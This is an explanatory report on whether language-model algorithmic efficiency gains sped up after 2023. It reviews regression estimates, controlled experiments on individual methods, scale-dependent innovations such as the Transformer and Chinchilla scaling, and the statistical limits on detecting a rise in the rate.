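# Whether algorithmic efficiency gains in language models sped up after 2023

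## What algorithmic efficiency is and what a faster rate would look like

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from an AI model per unit of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. It improves when better methods reach the same performance with less compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained published image classifiers and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system. The best design of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. For language models, the best-known estimate is a gain of about threefold a year up to 2023, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Researchers have since published much higher figures, and AI systems have begun to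 do part of the work of AI research. Whether the rate rose, and whether those systems raised it, depends on what one counts as compute, as performance and as a rise.

### Training a model and counting the compute

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output, to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers track it by the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting held-out text. The error for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Some papers report perplexity,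 the exponential of the loss, so loss equals log-perplexity. A loss of 2 means a perplexity of about 7.4, which is the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

Post-training makes a pretrained model useful. Developers train the model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. A person may judge the answers or, for mathematics and code, a program may check them. Reinforcement learning also produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models do better on hard problems but raise the inference cost, the cost of running a trained model per token or per task. Pretraining loss does not measure improvements from post-training or from extra compute at the time of use, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these have produced a growing share of capability gains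 since January 2025.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to count training compute, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One uses the model's size and the amount of training data. For each token, the forward pass, which makes a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so for these models N counts only the active parameters.

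The other way to count compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the duration of the run, and the share of peak speed that the run achieved, usually between 20% and 60%. The two counts typically agree to within a factor of two. That is close enough for regulators but not for measuring efficiency, since a twofold error in compute produces a twofold error in the measured saving. Analysts also usually leave out the compute that a larger model used to generate a smaller model's training data, which makes the smaller model look more efficient.

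### The curve and its shift

If a developer trains the same kind of model at several sizes and plots performance against the logarithm of training compute, the points rise along a regular curve. A formula fitted to such a curve is a scaling law. The one that Ho and colleagues start from gives the loss L as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the error that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. The remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to the data.

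A better method shifts the whole curve of performance against training compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this shift. The access effect is the horizontal change, a drop in the compute needed to reach a given performance. The performance effect is the vertical change, a gain in performance from the same compute. The horizontal distance between the old and new curves is the efficiency multiplier, the factor by which a method cuts the training compute needed for a fixed performance.

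Suppose an older method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a score of 60 on some test, and a newer one needs 2.5 × 10^24. The newer method's efficiency multiplier, relative to the older one, is 4. A model's effective compute is its training compute times this multiplier, so a developer who uses 10^25 FLOP with the newer method gets an effective compute of 4 × 10^25, the amount the older method would need to produce an equally capable model. If the developer then triples training compute to 3 × 10^25, effective compute reaches 1.2 × 10^26, which is twelve times the original 10^25, with a factor of 3 from the added compute and 4 from the newer method. Hernandez and Brown applied this calculation to the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. Compute had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency 25-fold, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold.

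But nobody ran the 4 × 10^25 FLOP training run with the older method. Hernandez and Brown define effective compute by imagining the old models scaled up with more compute, parameters, data and some tuning, but no new ideas. Researchers estimate it by extending the old method's scaling law well beyond the sizes anyone trained. The result also depends on the reference model, which is the older model or performance level they measure the savings against.

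A single multiplier can describe an efficiency gain only if the old and new curves run parallel, and sometimes they don't. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, according to a February 2026 newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI. A method whose multiplier grows with training compute is called a scale-dependent innovation. With such a method, measured efficiency can keep rising as training runs get bigger, even if nobody invents anything new.

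The vertical axis also requires a choice of performance measure. Loss is precise but covers only pretraining. Single benchmarks cover the finished model, but the best models soon score near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical model that gets around this by placing many benchmarks and AI models on one scale, even when two models were never tested on the same benchmark. The resulting score is a capability index. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the ECI and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164.

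### Halving times and yearly factors

Some researchers report the yearly factor by which efficiency improves, others the halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. The conversion is

yearly factor = 2^(12 / halving time in months)

| Halving time | Yearly factor | Powers of ten per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7× | 0.23 |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 0.45 |
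| 6 months | 4× | 0.60 |
| 3 months | 16× | 1.20 |
| 2 months | 64× | 1.81 |

Yearly factors exaggerate differences between fast rates. A one-month error in the halving time matters little at eight months (seven months gives 3.3× a year instead of 2.8×), but much more at three months (two months gives 64× instead of 16×). The last column gives a fairer comparison, in which a rate of 64× a year is four times as fast as one of 2.8×, although the yearly factor is 23 times as large.

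### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Aaron Scher, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), separates two quantities that are often both called "algorithmic progress". Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Anyone with release dates, benchmark scores and compute estimates can measure it. Frontier progress is the gain in the best attainable capability from better methods at a given amount of compute. It is much harder to measure because it involves estimating the result of a training run that nobody did.

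Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier. Once a strong model exists, other developers know that it is possible to build one and may learn how its makers did it. They can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the stronger one's outputs. In Epoch AI's example, if the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets developers match that run's capability with less compute, but does not produce a more capable model for the same 10^25 FLOP.

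There is also an argument for the opposite ordering. Hernandez and Brown note that their 44-fold figure covers only gains made after AlexNet, so it omits any compute AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up earlier models. They guess that such new capabilities might represent a further hundredfold gain or more.

The question about AI-assisted research depends on frontier progress, which is how far the leading companies would get if their research effort surged while their compute stayed the same. Most of the available data are about catch-up progress, which determines how soon a capability spreads to developers with smaller budgets.

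### What would count as a rise

If efficiency improves by the same factor every year, a graph of the logarithm of the efficiency multiplier against the date is a straight line, and its slope is the rate of improvement. If the rate rose, the line would become steeper and stay steeper.

A single jump in efficiency can look like a faster rate of improvement. Suppose efficiency triples every year and one discovery adds a further tenfold gain. Over a two-year window containing the discovery, the total gain is 3 × 3 × 10 = 90, or about 9.5-fold a year. Over the next two years, the rate returns to threefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a similar jump, of roughly tenfold, on benchmarks such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH (competition problems). Data that end soon after such a discovery cannot show whether the rate has risen or efficiency has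 jumped once. If companies take a few years to exploit the discovery fully, it will take that long to tell the difference.

A change of measure can also raise the estimate even if progress has not sped up. The threefold figure counts pretraining only, while several later estimates use benchmark scores of finished models, which include at least some of the gains from post-training. Isolating the change over time requires applying the same measure to both periods. Even then, the uncertainty is large. The error bars on the pretraining estimates that Epoch AI collected run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The newsletter's author thinks progress may have sped up in recent years but is unsure what the rate was before post-training became more important.

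Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* shows how to test whether growth in a consistent series has sped up. It fits a straight line and several faster-growing curves to each of four capability measures, then checks which best predicts held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. These results don't isolate algorithmic efficiency, because capability also rises when companies use more compute.

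The AI evaluation organisation METR used a much stricter definition in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025). It asked forecasters how likely it was that, before 2029, some two-year period would bring as large a relative gain in effective compute as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would require progress three times as fast. METR defined the gain between two models as the extra compute a team would need to match the later model with the earlier model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. No benchmark spans such a range, so a hypothetical panel of experts would judge when two models were equally good, based on their economic value.

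This would be hard to achieve through algorithms alone. If compute grows fourfold a year, close to the 4.1-fold that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and about three-million-fold in six years. Fitting that growth into two years would require effective compute to grow about 1,700-fold a year. With compute still growing fourfold, efficiency would have to improve about 430-fold a year, a halving time of about six weeks. Even doubling the rate of efficiency gains, from threefold to ninefold a year, would fall far short. The median forecast was 20% among METR's eight experts and 8% among its ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Both groups thought that post-training was the part most likely to accelerate and that a large speed-up in physical compute was unlikely.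 With 18 participants, these figures are only suggestive.

### What AI-assisted research would predict

If AI systems are speeding up AI research, efficiency should rise faster from about the time when the tools became capable, it should go on doing so, and it should do so without faster growth in compute. *Persistence* is the most demanding of these conditions, for a reason that a simple model makes plain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) borrows a standard equation from the economics of ideas. With M for the efficiency multiplier and X for the compute spent on experiments,

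dM/dt ∝ M^(1−β) × X^λ

where β and λ are positive. Dividing by M gives a growth rate proportional to X^λ / M^β, so each further gain is harder to find than the last. The rate holds steady only while X keeps growing, and it then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of X. Suppose that AI labour simply adds to the research input X, an extension of the model. Tools that double the input once would raise the rate for a while, until M caught up and the rate sank back. A lasting rise requires tools that keep improving.

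The equation also explains the condition on compute. If companies expand their experiments faster than before, efficiency improves faster even without help from AI researchers. Larger training runs have a similar effect because some innovations depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to such innovations. Conversely, scarce compute could hide a real contribution from AI tools. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of experiments and that each new model takes months to train, though it finds plausible ways around both obstacles.

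One of the few direct signs is recent. Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa of Epoch AI examined contributions to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and found that the share of working days on which contributors merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. A steeper slope that began in early 2024 would probably need another explanation.

The evidence on the rate of algorithmic efficiency gains comes from regressions on published models, controlled experiments on single methods, comparisons of released models, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, inference prices, pretraining-loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic, and capability indices.

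## Regressions on published models up to 2023

The threefold yearly gain comes from a regression that Ho and colleagues fitted to the published results of language models from 2012 to 2023. The regression attributes part of each model's performance to its size and training data, and part to its publication date. A later date adds no compute, so they credit the part associated with the date to better methods.

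### The models and the tests

The formula needs four facts about each model: its perplexity on a standard body of text, its number of parameters, the amount of data it trained on and its publication date. Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 models, most of them from about 200 papers, and ran the perplexity tests themselves for 25. Only about 231 of the models had all four.

The models were tested on WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Researchers had reported perplexity on these collections for many years, so the recurrent networks of 2012 and the Transformers of 2023 have scores on the same measure. Most of the models are small by current standards. Of those with known training compute, about 80% used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, while Llama 3.1 405B used nearly 4,000 times the top of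 that range.

Ho and colleagues kept at most three models from any one paper, because near-copies would have made the evidence look stronger than it was. (The paper on Meta's OPT models alone had supplied 14.) They also dropped models that used distillation, compression or text retrieval, because they expected these to scale differently.

### From the formula to a halving time

The scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β has no date in it. To add one, Ho and colleagues suppose that better methods make each parameter and each token of training data worth more every year. They define effective parameters and effective data as

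N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

where t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are constant growth rates. If g_D is 0.9, for example, a model that trains on a trillion tokens gets as much from them as a model of the previous year got from 2.5 trillion. The effective quantities then replace N and D in the scaling law. The preferred formula also leaves out E, the error that no model can remove, because the data were too noisy to pin it down:

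L = A/(N_eff)^α + B/(D_eff)^β

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. The halving time in years is therefore

T = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

In the regression, the loss falls with the date at a rate of 0.036 a year for data, and it falls with the size of the data set according to the exponent β, which is 0.040. The ratio of these figures, 0.90, is g_D. The corresponding figures for parameters are 0.004 and 0.068, which give a g_N of 0.06. The sum of g_D and g_N is 0.96, which gives a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to 100 random resamples of their models and got a median halving time of 8.4 months, with 95% of the results between 4.5 and 14.3 months.

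These numbers suggest that nearly all the progress came from better use of data and almost none from better use of parameters, but the evidence for this split is weak. Neither date coefficient differs reliably from zero, and across the resamples one tends to rise when the other falls, so only their combined effect is stable. The regression also cannot separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training text, so the halving time includes both.

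Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Their preferred version uses separate values of A and B for each test but a single rate of progress for all three. Its predictions account for about 91% of the variation among the left-out models.

Ho and colleagues' preprint of March 2024 reported a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Their NeurIPS paper later that year kept the 8-month estimate but gave an interval of 2 to 22 months, labeled 90% in the abstract and 95% in the body. The wider interval comes from pooling many versions of the formula, with a median of 7.5 months, so it also reflects doubt about which version is right. The preferred formula now gave 6.1 months, or 3.9-fold a year, close to the fourfold that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,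 guessed in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI now gives the result as threefold a year, with a range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

### Choices and biases that move the estimate

The 8-month figure changes little when E is restored to the formula (8.8 months) or when the analysis allows for differences in how models split text into tokens (8.0 months). It is more sensitive to how one counts data. Some models are trained on the same text several times, and counting every pass while dropping the models with an unknown number of passes lowers the median to 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.4 to 20.9.

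Ho and colleagues also tried a cruder method that needs no formula. They chose a reference model, found later models with about the same loss, and measured how fast the training compute fell. The halving time was 5.9 months (a factor of 4.1 per year) with OpenAI's GPT-2 as the reference, 6.9 months (3.3) with DeepMind's Gopher and 14.9 months (1.7) with Nvidia's Megatron-LM. They preferred the regression partly because the result of this method depended so much on the choice of reference model.

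A more serious objection is that the formula treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that some developers have better methods than others, and that they choose their compute after seeing how well those methods work. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, their models have a lower loss for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole difference to data and underestimates progress over time. If good methods instead let developers use less data, the regression overestimates progress.

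To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated results for models with the same dates and data sizes as the real ones, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the quality of methods had a correlation of 0.5 with the amount of data, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

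There is some evidence that the actual estimate is too high. In controlled experiments, where the method stays fixed and this bias cannot arise, researchers have found a β of about 0.37, while the regression gives about 0.04. Calculating g_D involves dividing by β, so a value nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Correcting for this would turn a halving time of 8 months into one of six years, a gain of about 12% a year. Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues propose one: steep and shallow scaling laws have similar slopes at the scale of most of their models, so it is hard to tell them apart from the data. Ho nonetheless called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a 2026 piece for Epoch AI. He added that Whitfill had found a bug in the original code that had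 little effect on the numbers.

A constant bias would largely cancel out in a comparison between two periods. But the bias would distort the comparison if the link between good methods and large training runs changed, which may well have happened when a few companies began to spend far more than everyone else.

The estimate is an average, and nobody has directly observed the 22,000-fold gain it implies when compounded from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues found no direct saving of even 10,000-fold among their models. They warned that some methods help only at certain scales, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* later traced much of the 22,000-fold gain to this dependence on scale.

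### Did the rate change between 2012 and 2023?

Because the formula assumes a constant rate, Ho and colleagues had to modify it to look for a change. They added a variable equal to 0 for models from before a cutoff year and 1 for later models, so that the halving time could differ between the two periods. They tried several cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. The median halving time was shorter after every cutoff, but only slightly, except with the cutoff at the start of 2017, after which the rate was much faster. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and no clear slowdown after the Transformer appeared in 2017. They called the test "statistically under-powered", meaning it could easily have missed a smaller change.

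The jump at 2017 is hard to interpret. Few models in the data predate that year, so the earlier rate is especially uncertain. The Transformer was also a large one-time gain, which can look like a faster rate. The conference version estimates that it cut the compute needed at the scale of 10^25 FLOP by a factor of 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

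Changes in measurement can also distort estimates of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. In one experiment, switching from whole words to word pieces lowered the perplexity of an otherwise unchanged network by about 30%, equivalent to more than three years of progress. They suspect this switch exaggerates progress from around the time of the first GPT models.

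Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among several causes, to split performance gains between larger scale and better algorithms. In the conference version, algorithms account for about 44% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 13% of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to Gopher in 2021. They favour the explanation that compute grew faster, particularly around 2018 and 2019, so the share due to algorithms could have shrunk even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

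### The older figure for image classification

The 44-fold efficiency gain that Hernandez and Brown measured over seven years comes to 1.7-fold a year, compared with threefold for language models. This difference does not establish an acceleration, because the two estimates cover overlapping years (2012 to 2019 and 2012 to 2023) and differ in both task and method.

Even in Hernandez and Brown's own data, the rate of progress depends on the task. They calculated that the 2017 Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 model to reach the same performance in machine translation. That is a 3.9-fold gain a year, or a halving time of six months. Efficiency was therefore already rising much faster in this language task than in image classification midway through the period they studied.

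The estimated rate also depends on the method. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a regression, similar to the one for language models, on about a hundred computer-vision models tested on ImageNet, the image collection that Hernandez and Brown also used. It gave a halving time of nine months (95% interval 4 to 25), or 2.5-fold a year, compared with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Their method of retraining old models is sensitive to training settings. Adjusting the schedule for reducing the size of the training steps was often enough alone to raise the measured saving by a factor of two to four. The same kind of regression gives similar yearly gains for images (2.5-fold) and language (2.8-fold), which leaves little difference to attribute to a speed-up over time.

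### Would a doubled rate have shown up?

If the rate of efficiency gains doubled, the halving time would fall from 8 months to 4. The table compares this with the intervals in the two versions of the paper. It also lists halvings per year, which rise in proportion to the rate.

| Estimate | Halving time | Halvings per year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end, conference version | 22 months | 0.55 | 1.5× |
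| Slow end, preprint | 14 months | 0.86 | 1.8× |
| Central estimate | 8 months | 1.5 | 2.8× |
| Fast end, preprint | 5 months | 2.4 | 5.3× |
| Double the central rate | 4 months | 3 | 8× |
| Fast end, conference version | 2 months | 6 | 64× |

A rate of eightfold a year lies outside the preprint's interval but well inside the conference version's. Lying outside the preprint's interval is not enough to show a speedup, because an estimate for the years after 2023 would have its own errors.

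A doubling of the rate would be just detectable if the regression were repeated on an equally good set of newer models. The preprint's interval is roughly ±0.8 halvings a year, so the difference between two independent estimates would have a margin about √2 times as wide, or ±1.1. A doubling would add 1.5 halvings a year. An equally good set would need about as many models as before, spread over another eleven years.

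Only three years have passed since 2023. For a simple trend line with a fixed number of points, the margin of error is inversely proportional to the length of the period. Estimating the new rate from three years of data instead of eleven would widen its margin from ±0.8 to about ±2.8 halvings a year, and the margin on the difference between the old and new rates would be about ±2.9. For the increase to exceed that margin, the rate would have to rise from 1.5 to about 4.4 halvings a year, or from 2.8-fold to about 21-fold a year. Even a true rise of that size would be missed about half the time. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that researchers could collect as many usable models in three years as they previously did in eleven.

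A rise is even harder to detect with the conference version's interval. Its margin is about ±2.7 halvings a year, and an estimate from three years of data would have a margin of about ±10, too wide to reveal any plausible rise. Some of this width comes from disagreement between versions of the formula, which would shift the estimates for both periods together. The true margin on the difference is therefore probably smaller, but there is no published figure for how much.

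Ho and colleagues also repeated the fit using only the non-Transformer models, about half the data. The central estimate of the halving time hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that methods were getting worse, so the regression on half the data could no longer establish that there had been any progress.

### Extending the series beyond 2023

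More data would help, but leading companies rarely publish parameter counts or the size of their training data, so the formula's four inputs are no longer all available for the most important models. For GPT-4, released in 2023, Ho and colleagues could cite only rumours that it was a mixture of experts and outside reports on the number of passes over its training text. A simpler regression could use training compute alone, but Epoch AI notes that outsiders often don't know that either.

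Developers also now seldom report perplexity on WikiText or the Penn Treebank, and instead advertise scores on mathematics, coding and reasoning. Outsiders can measure perplexity only on models whose token probabilities are available, and many commercial products don't provide them. The newer benchmarks can't replace the older tests for tracking progress over many years, because models reach the maximum score on most of them within one or two years.

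The most important gap is post-training. Ho told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that the approach "doesn't measure algorithmic progress on downstream tasks like coding and math problems". A regression on perplexity would therefore miss most of what reasoning models added from late 2024 onwards. Public data on post-training compute are too sparse to estimate a separate trend. The rule against distilled models would also cause problems now that many developers train on text written by stronger models.

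Epoch AI's list of its work on software progress, which runs to September 2026, includes no rerun of the regression on newer models. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, shows training compute for leading language models growing fivefold a year since 2020 but gives no rate for algorithmic efficiency.

The nearest thing to a successor is in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, with Ho as its first author. It replaces perplexity with a capability index and relates the index C to training compute F by

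C = k × log F + b

where k is the gain in capability from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, using models of different sizes that shared a training recipe. They then measured how quickly b rose among the leading models, excluding distilled ones. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, compute needs fall by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The result depends heavily on k, and estimates from the separate Llama generations span 1-fold to 50-fold.

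The new estimate of sixfold is about twice the old central figure, but that doesn't show that the rate doubled. The new estimate uses benchmark scores, which are a broader measure than perplexity, and its range contains the preprint's entire interval. The researchers describe their result as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

In February 2026, Ho's personal best guess for algorithmic efficiency gains was about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The estimate includes all training compute and post-training gains, so it too covers more than the 2024 regression. He and Whitfill had argued in a November 2025 Epoch AI newsletter that running experiments was the best way to get better evidence.

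## Controlled experiments on individual methods

A researcher who trains two models that differ in only one method can directly measure how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. This avoids the selection problem that Whitfill found in regressions. But these experiments are expensive, so academic ones use very small models, and applying their results to commercial models requires a great deal of extrapolation.

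*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, uses controlled experiments on individual methods to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain up to 2023 that Ho and colleagues reported.

### Swapping one method at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. They replaced one component at a time with an older one, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose 5.3 because it was the lowest loss that every version could reach.

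| Older method | Newer method | Efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent (SGD) | AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | 1.87× |
| Rescaling the signal after each layer | Rescaling it before each layer | 1.87× |
| Sinusoidal encoding of word position | Rotary encoding | 1.44× |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Layer normalisation | RMSNorm, a simpler form of it | 1.09× |
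| Older schedules for reducing the step size | Newer schedules | under 1.05× |

These are modest gains for methods that most developers now use. The papers that introduced these methods generally reported larger gains. Part of the AdamW figure also depends on tuning. SGD did very badly until the researchers used small batches of data, and a 2026 revision of the paper lowers AdamW's advantage to 1.67-fold.

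The gains from individual methods also don't multiply when the methods are combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four of the older components at once. Multiplying the separate results predicted that the modern version would be 3.4 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Removing one part from a design that evolved around it reduces efficiency more than going back to the whole older design, so single-method tests exaggerate what each method contributed. Estimates for the years since 2023 that multiply together the savings developers advertise for each new technique may be too high for the same reason.

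Some important methods were too hard to test at this size. For mixtures of experts, Gundlach and colleagues used a gain of about twofold reported by other researchers. They left tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens, out of their total, although one study they cite found that an inefficient scheme can add 68% to training cost. They ran no experiments on training data because losses measured on different bodies of text are hard to compare. They put the gains from methods that help equally at every scale at well under a hundredfold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

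### Two changes whose benefit grows with compute

To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. For each design they fitted a scaling law for the best loss attainable with training compute C:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−a)

The constant 1.9 is the estimated error that no model can remove. In the revised paper, A is 86.2 and a is 0.093 for the modern Transformer, while A is 39.7 and a is 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's larger exponent, a, means that its loss falls faster as compute grows.

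These figures show that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. With 10^15 FLOP, the Transformer reaches a loss of about 5.4. By its formula, the LSTM needs about 6 × 10^15 FLOP to match that loss, so the Transformer's efficiency multiplier is about 6. With 10^16 FLOP, the Transformer reaches 4.7, and the LSTM would need about 1.5 × 10^17 to match it, a multiplier of about 15. The multiplier grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or roughly C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute makes it about 2.4 times as large, even though the design stays the same. By contrast, the exponent barely differed between the retro and modern Transformers, or between Transformers trained with SGD and with AdamW.

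The other scale-dependent change concerns how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, a developer with ten times the compute would use about five times as many parameters but only twice as much data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that the two should grow at roughly the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated, without running experiments, how much compute a developer would waste by following the older rule, assuming DeepMind's formula for the loss is correct. They estimate that the newer rule saves about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4-fold at 10^22 and a little over 9-fold at 2 × 10^23. The saving grows with scale even though both rules produce models of the same design.

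They then placed both changes on a timeline. The training compute of notable models grew about 4.2-fold a year, so they assigned a typical compute to each year and read off the gain at that scale. In the first version of the paper, this method accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.23-fold a year. Scale-dependent changes contributed 2,700-fold of this, or 89% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total was about a third of the 22,000-fold estimate, and they suggest that better data, tokenisers or many small innovations could explain the difference. Extending the calculation to the 2 × 10^23 FLOP of 2025 gave 21,400-fold. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributed 846-fold and the Chinchilla rebalancing nearly tenfold.

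The totals are very uncertain. The experiments stopped at around 10^17 FLOP, so the 2025 figure depends on extrapolating two fitted lines to about a million times more compute. The revised paper puts the 2023 total at 3,360-fold, half the original figure, and shows that it depends heavily on the small difference between the two lines' exponents. Making that difference 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the lines fixed at the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP, gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Letting the lines shift at 10^16 FLOP as well widens the range to between 17-fold and about two million-fold.

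Differences in tuning also make the comparison uncertain, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. A better training recipe for large LSTMs might narrow the gap considerably.

The evidence that scale mattered is stronger than the evidence for any of the totals. The Transformer and Chinchilla changes accounted for most of the gain under every assumption that Gundlach and colleagues tried. A University of Chicago team reached a similar conclusion from a literature survey and some small tests, summarized in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. The team found that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

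### How compute growth can pass for new ideas

Suppose nobody had invented anything after the Transformer, and an analyst kept measuring efficiency against the LSTM. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, the exponent of 0.39 implies that measured efficiency would rise about 1.75-fold a year, a halving time of 15 months. If compute growth rose to tenfold a year, measured efficiency would rise 2.4-fold a year and the halving time would drop to 9 months. The analyst would report an acceleration even though no one had found a new method. If compute stopped growing, measured efficiency would stop rising too.

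On this basis, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that compute, not the passage of time, may explain most algorithmic progress, though they present this as a question their results raise, not a finding. The same problem probably affects Ho and colleagues' regression, which allows for each model's size and data but uses the same exponents for LSTMs and Transformers. If Transformers gain more than LSTMs from each extra unit of compute, the formula cannot represent the surplus as an effect of compute. Later models were also larger, so much of the surplus probably ends up in the part of the formula that depends on the date.

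Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) calculates how much the measured efficiency gain depends on compute. At the compute developers actually used, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the same methods give only a 155-fold gain, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, so efficiency at fixed compute has risen far more slowly since its introduction.

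The choice of reference model has an even larger effect. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with LSTMs, these models become about 63% more efficient each year in the first version of the paper, a little slower than the revised exponents imply. Compared with Transformers without the mixture-of-experts design, the same models have a constant twofold advantage in the paper's analysis, so the yearly rate of improvement is zero.

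This suggests two ways the measured rate could have risen since 2023 without new ideas arriving faster. One is faster growth in compute, but there is little sign of a change large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Raising compute growth from 4.2-fold to fivefold a year would increase the rate in the example above only from about 1.75-fold to 1.87-fold.

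Measured efficiency growth can also speed up when developers adopt another scale-dependent method. The new method's advantage grows with compute and adds to those of earlier methods, so measured efficiency rises faster for as long as compute keeps growing. A single discovery would then make the trend steeper instead of causing a one-time jump, which would be much harder to distinguish from a real increase in the pace of research.

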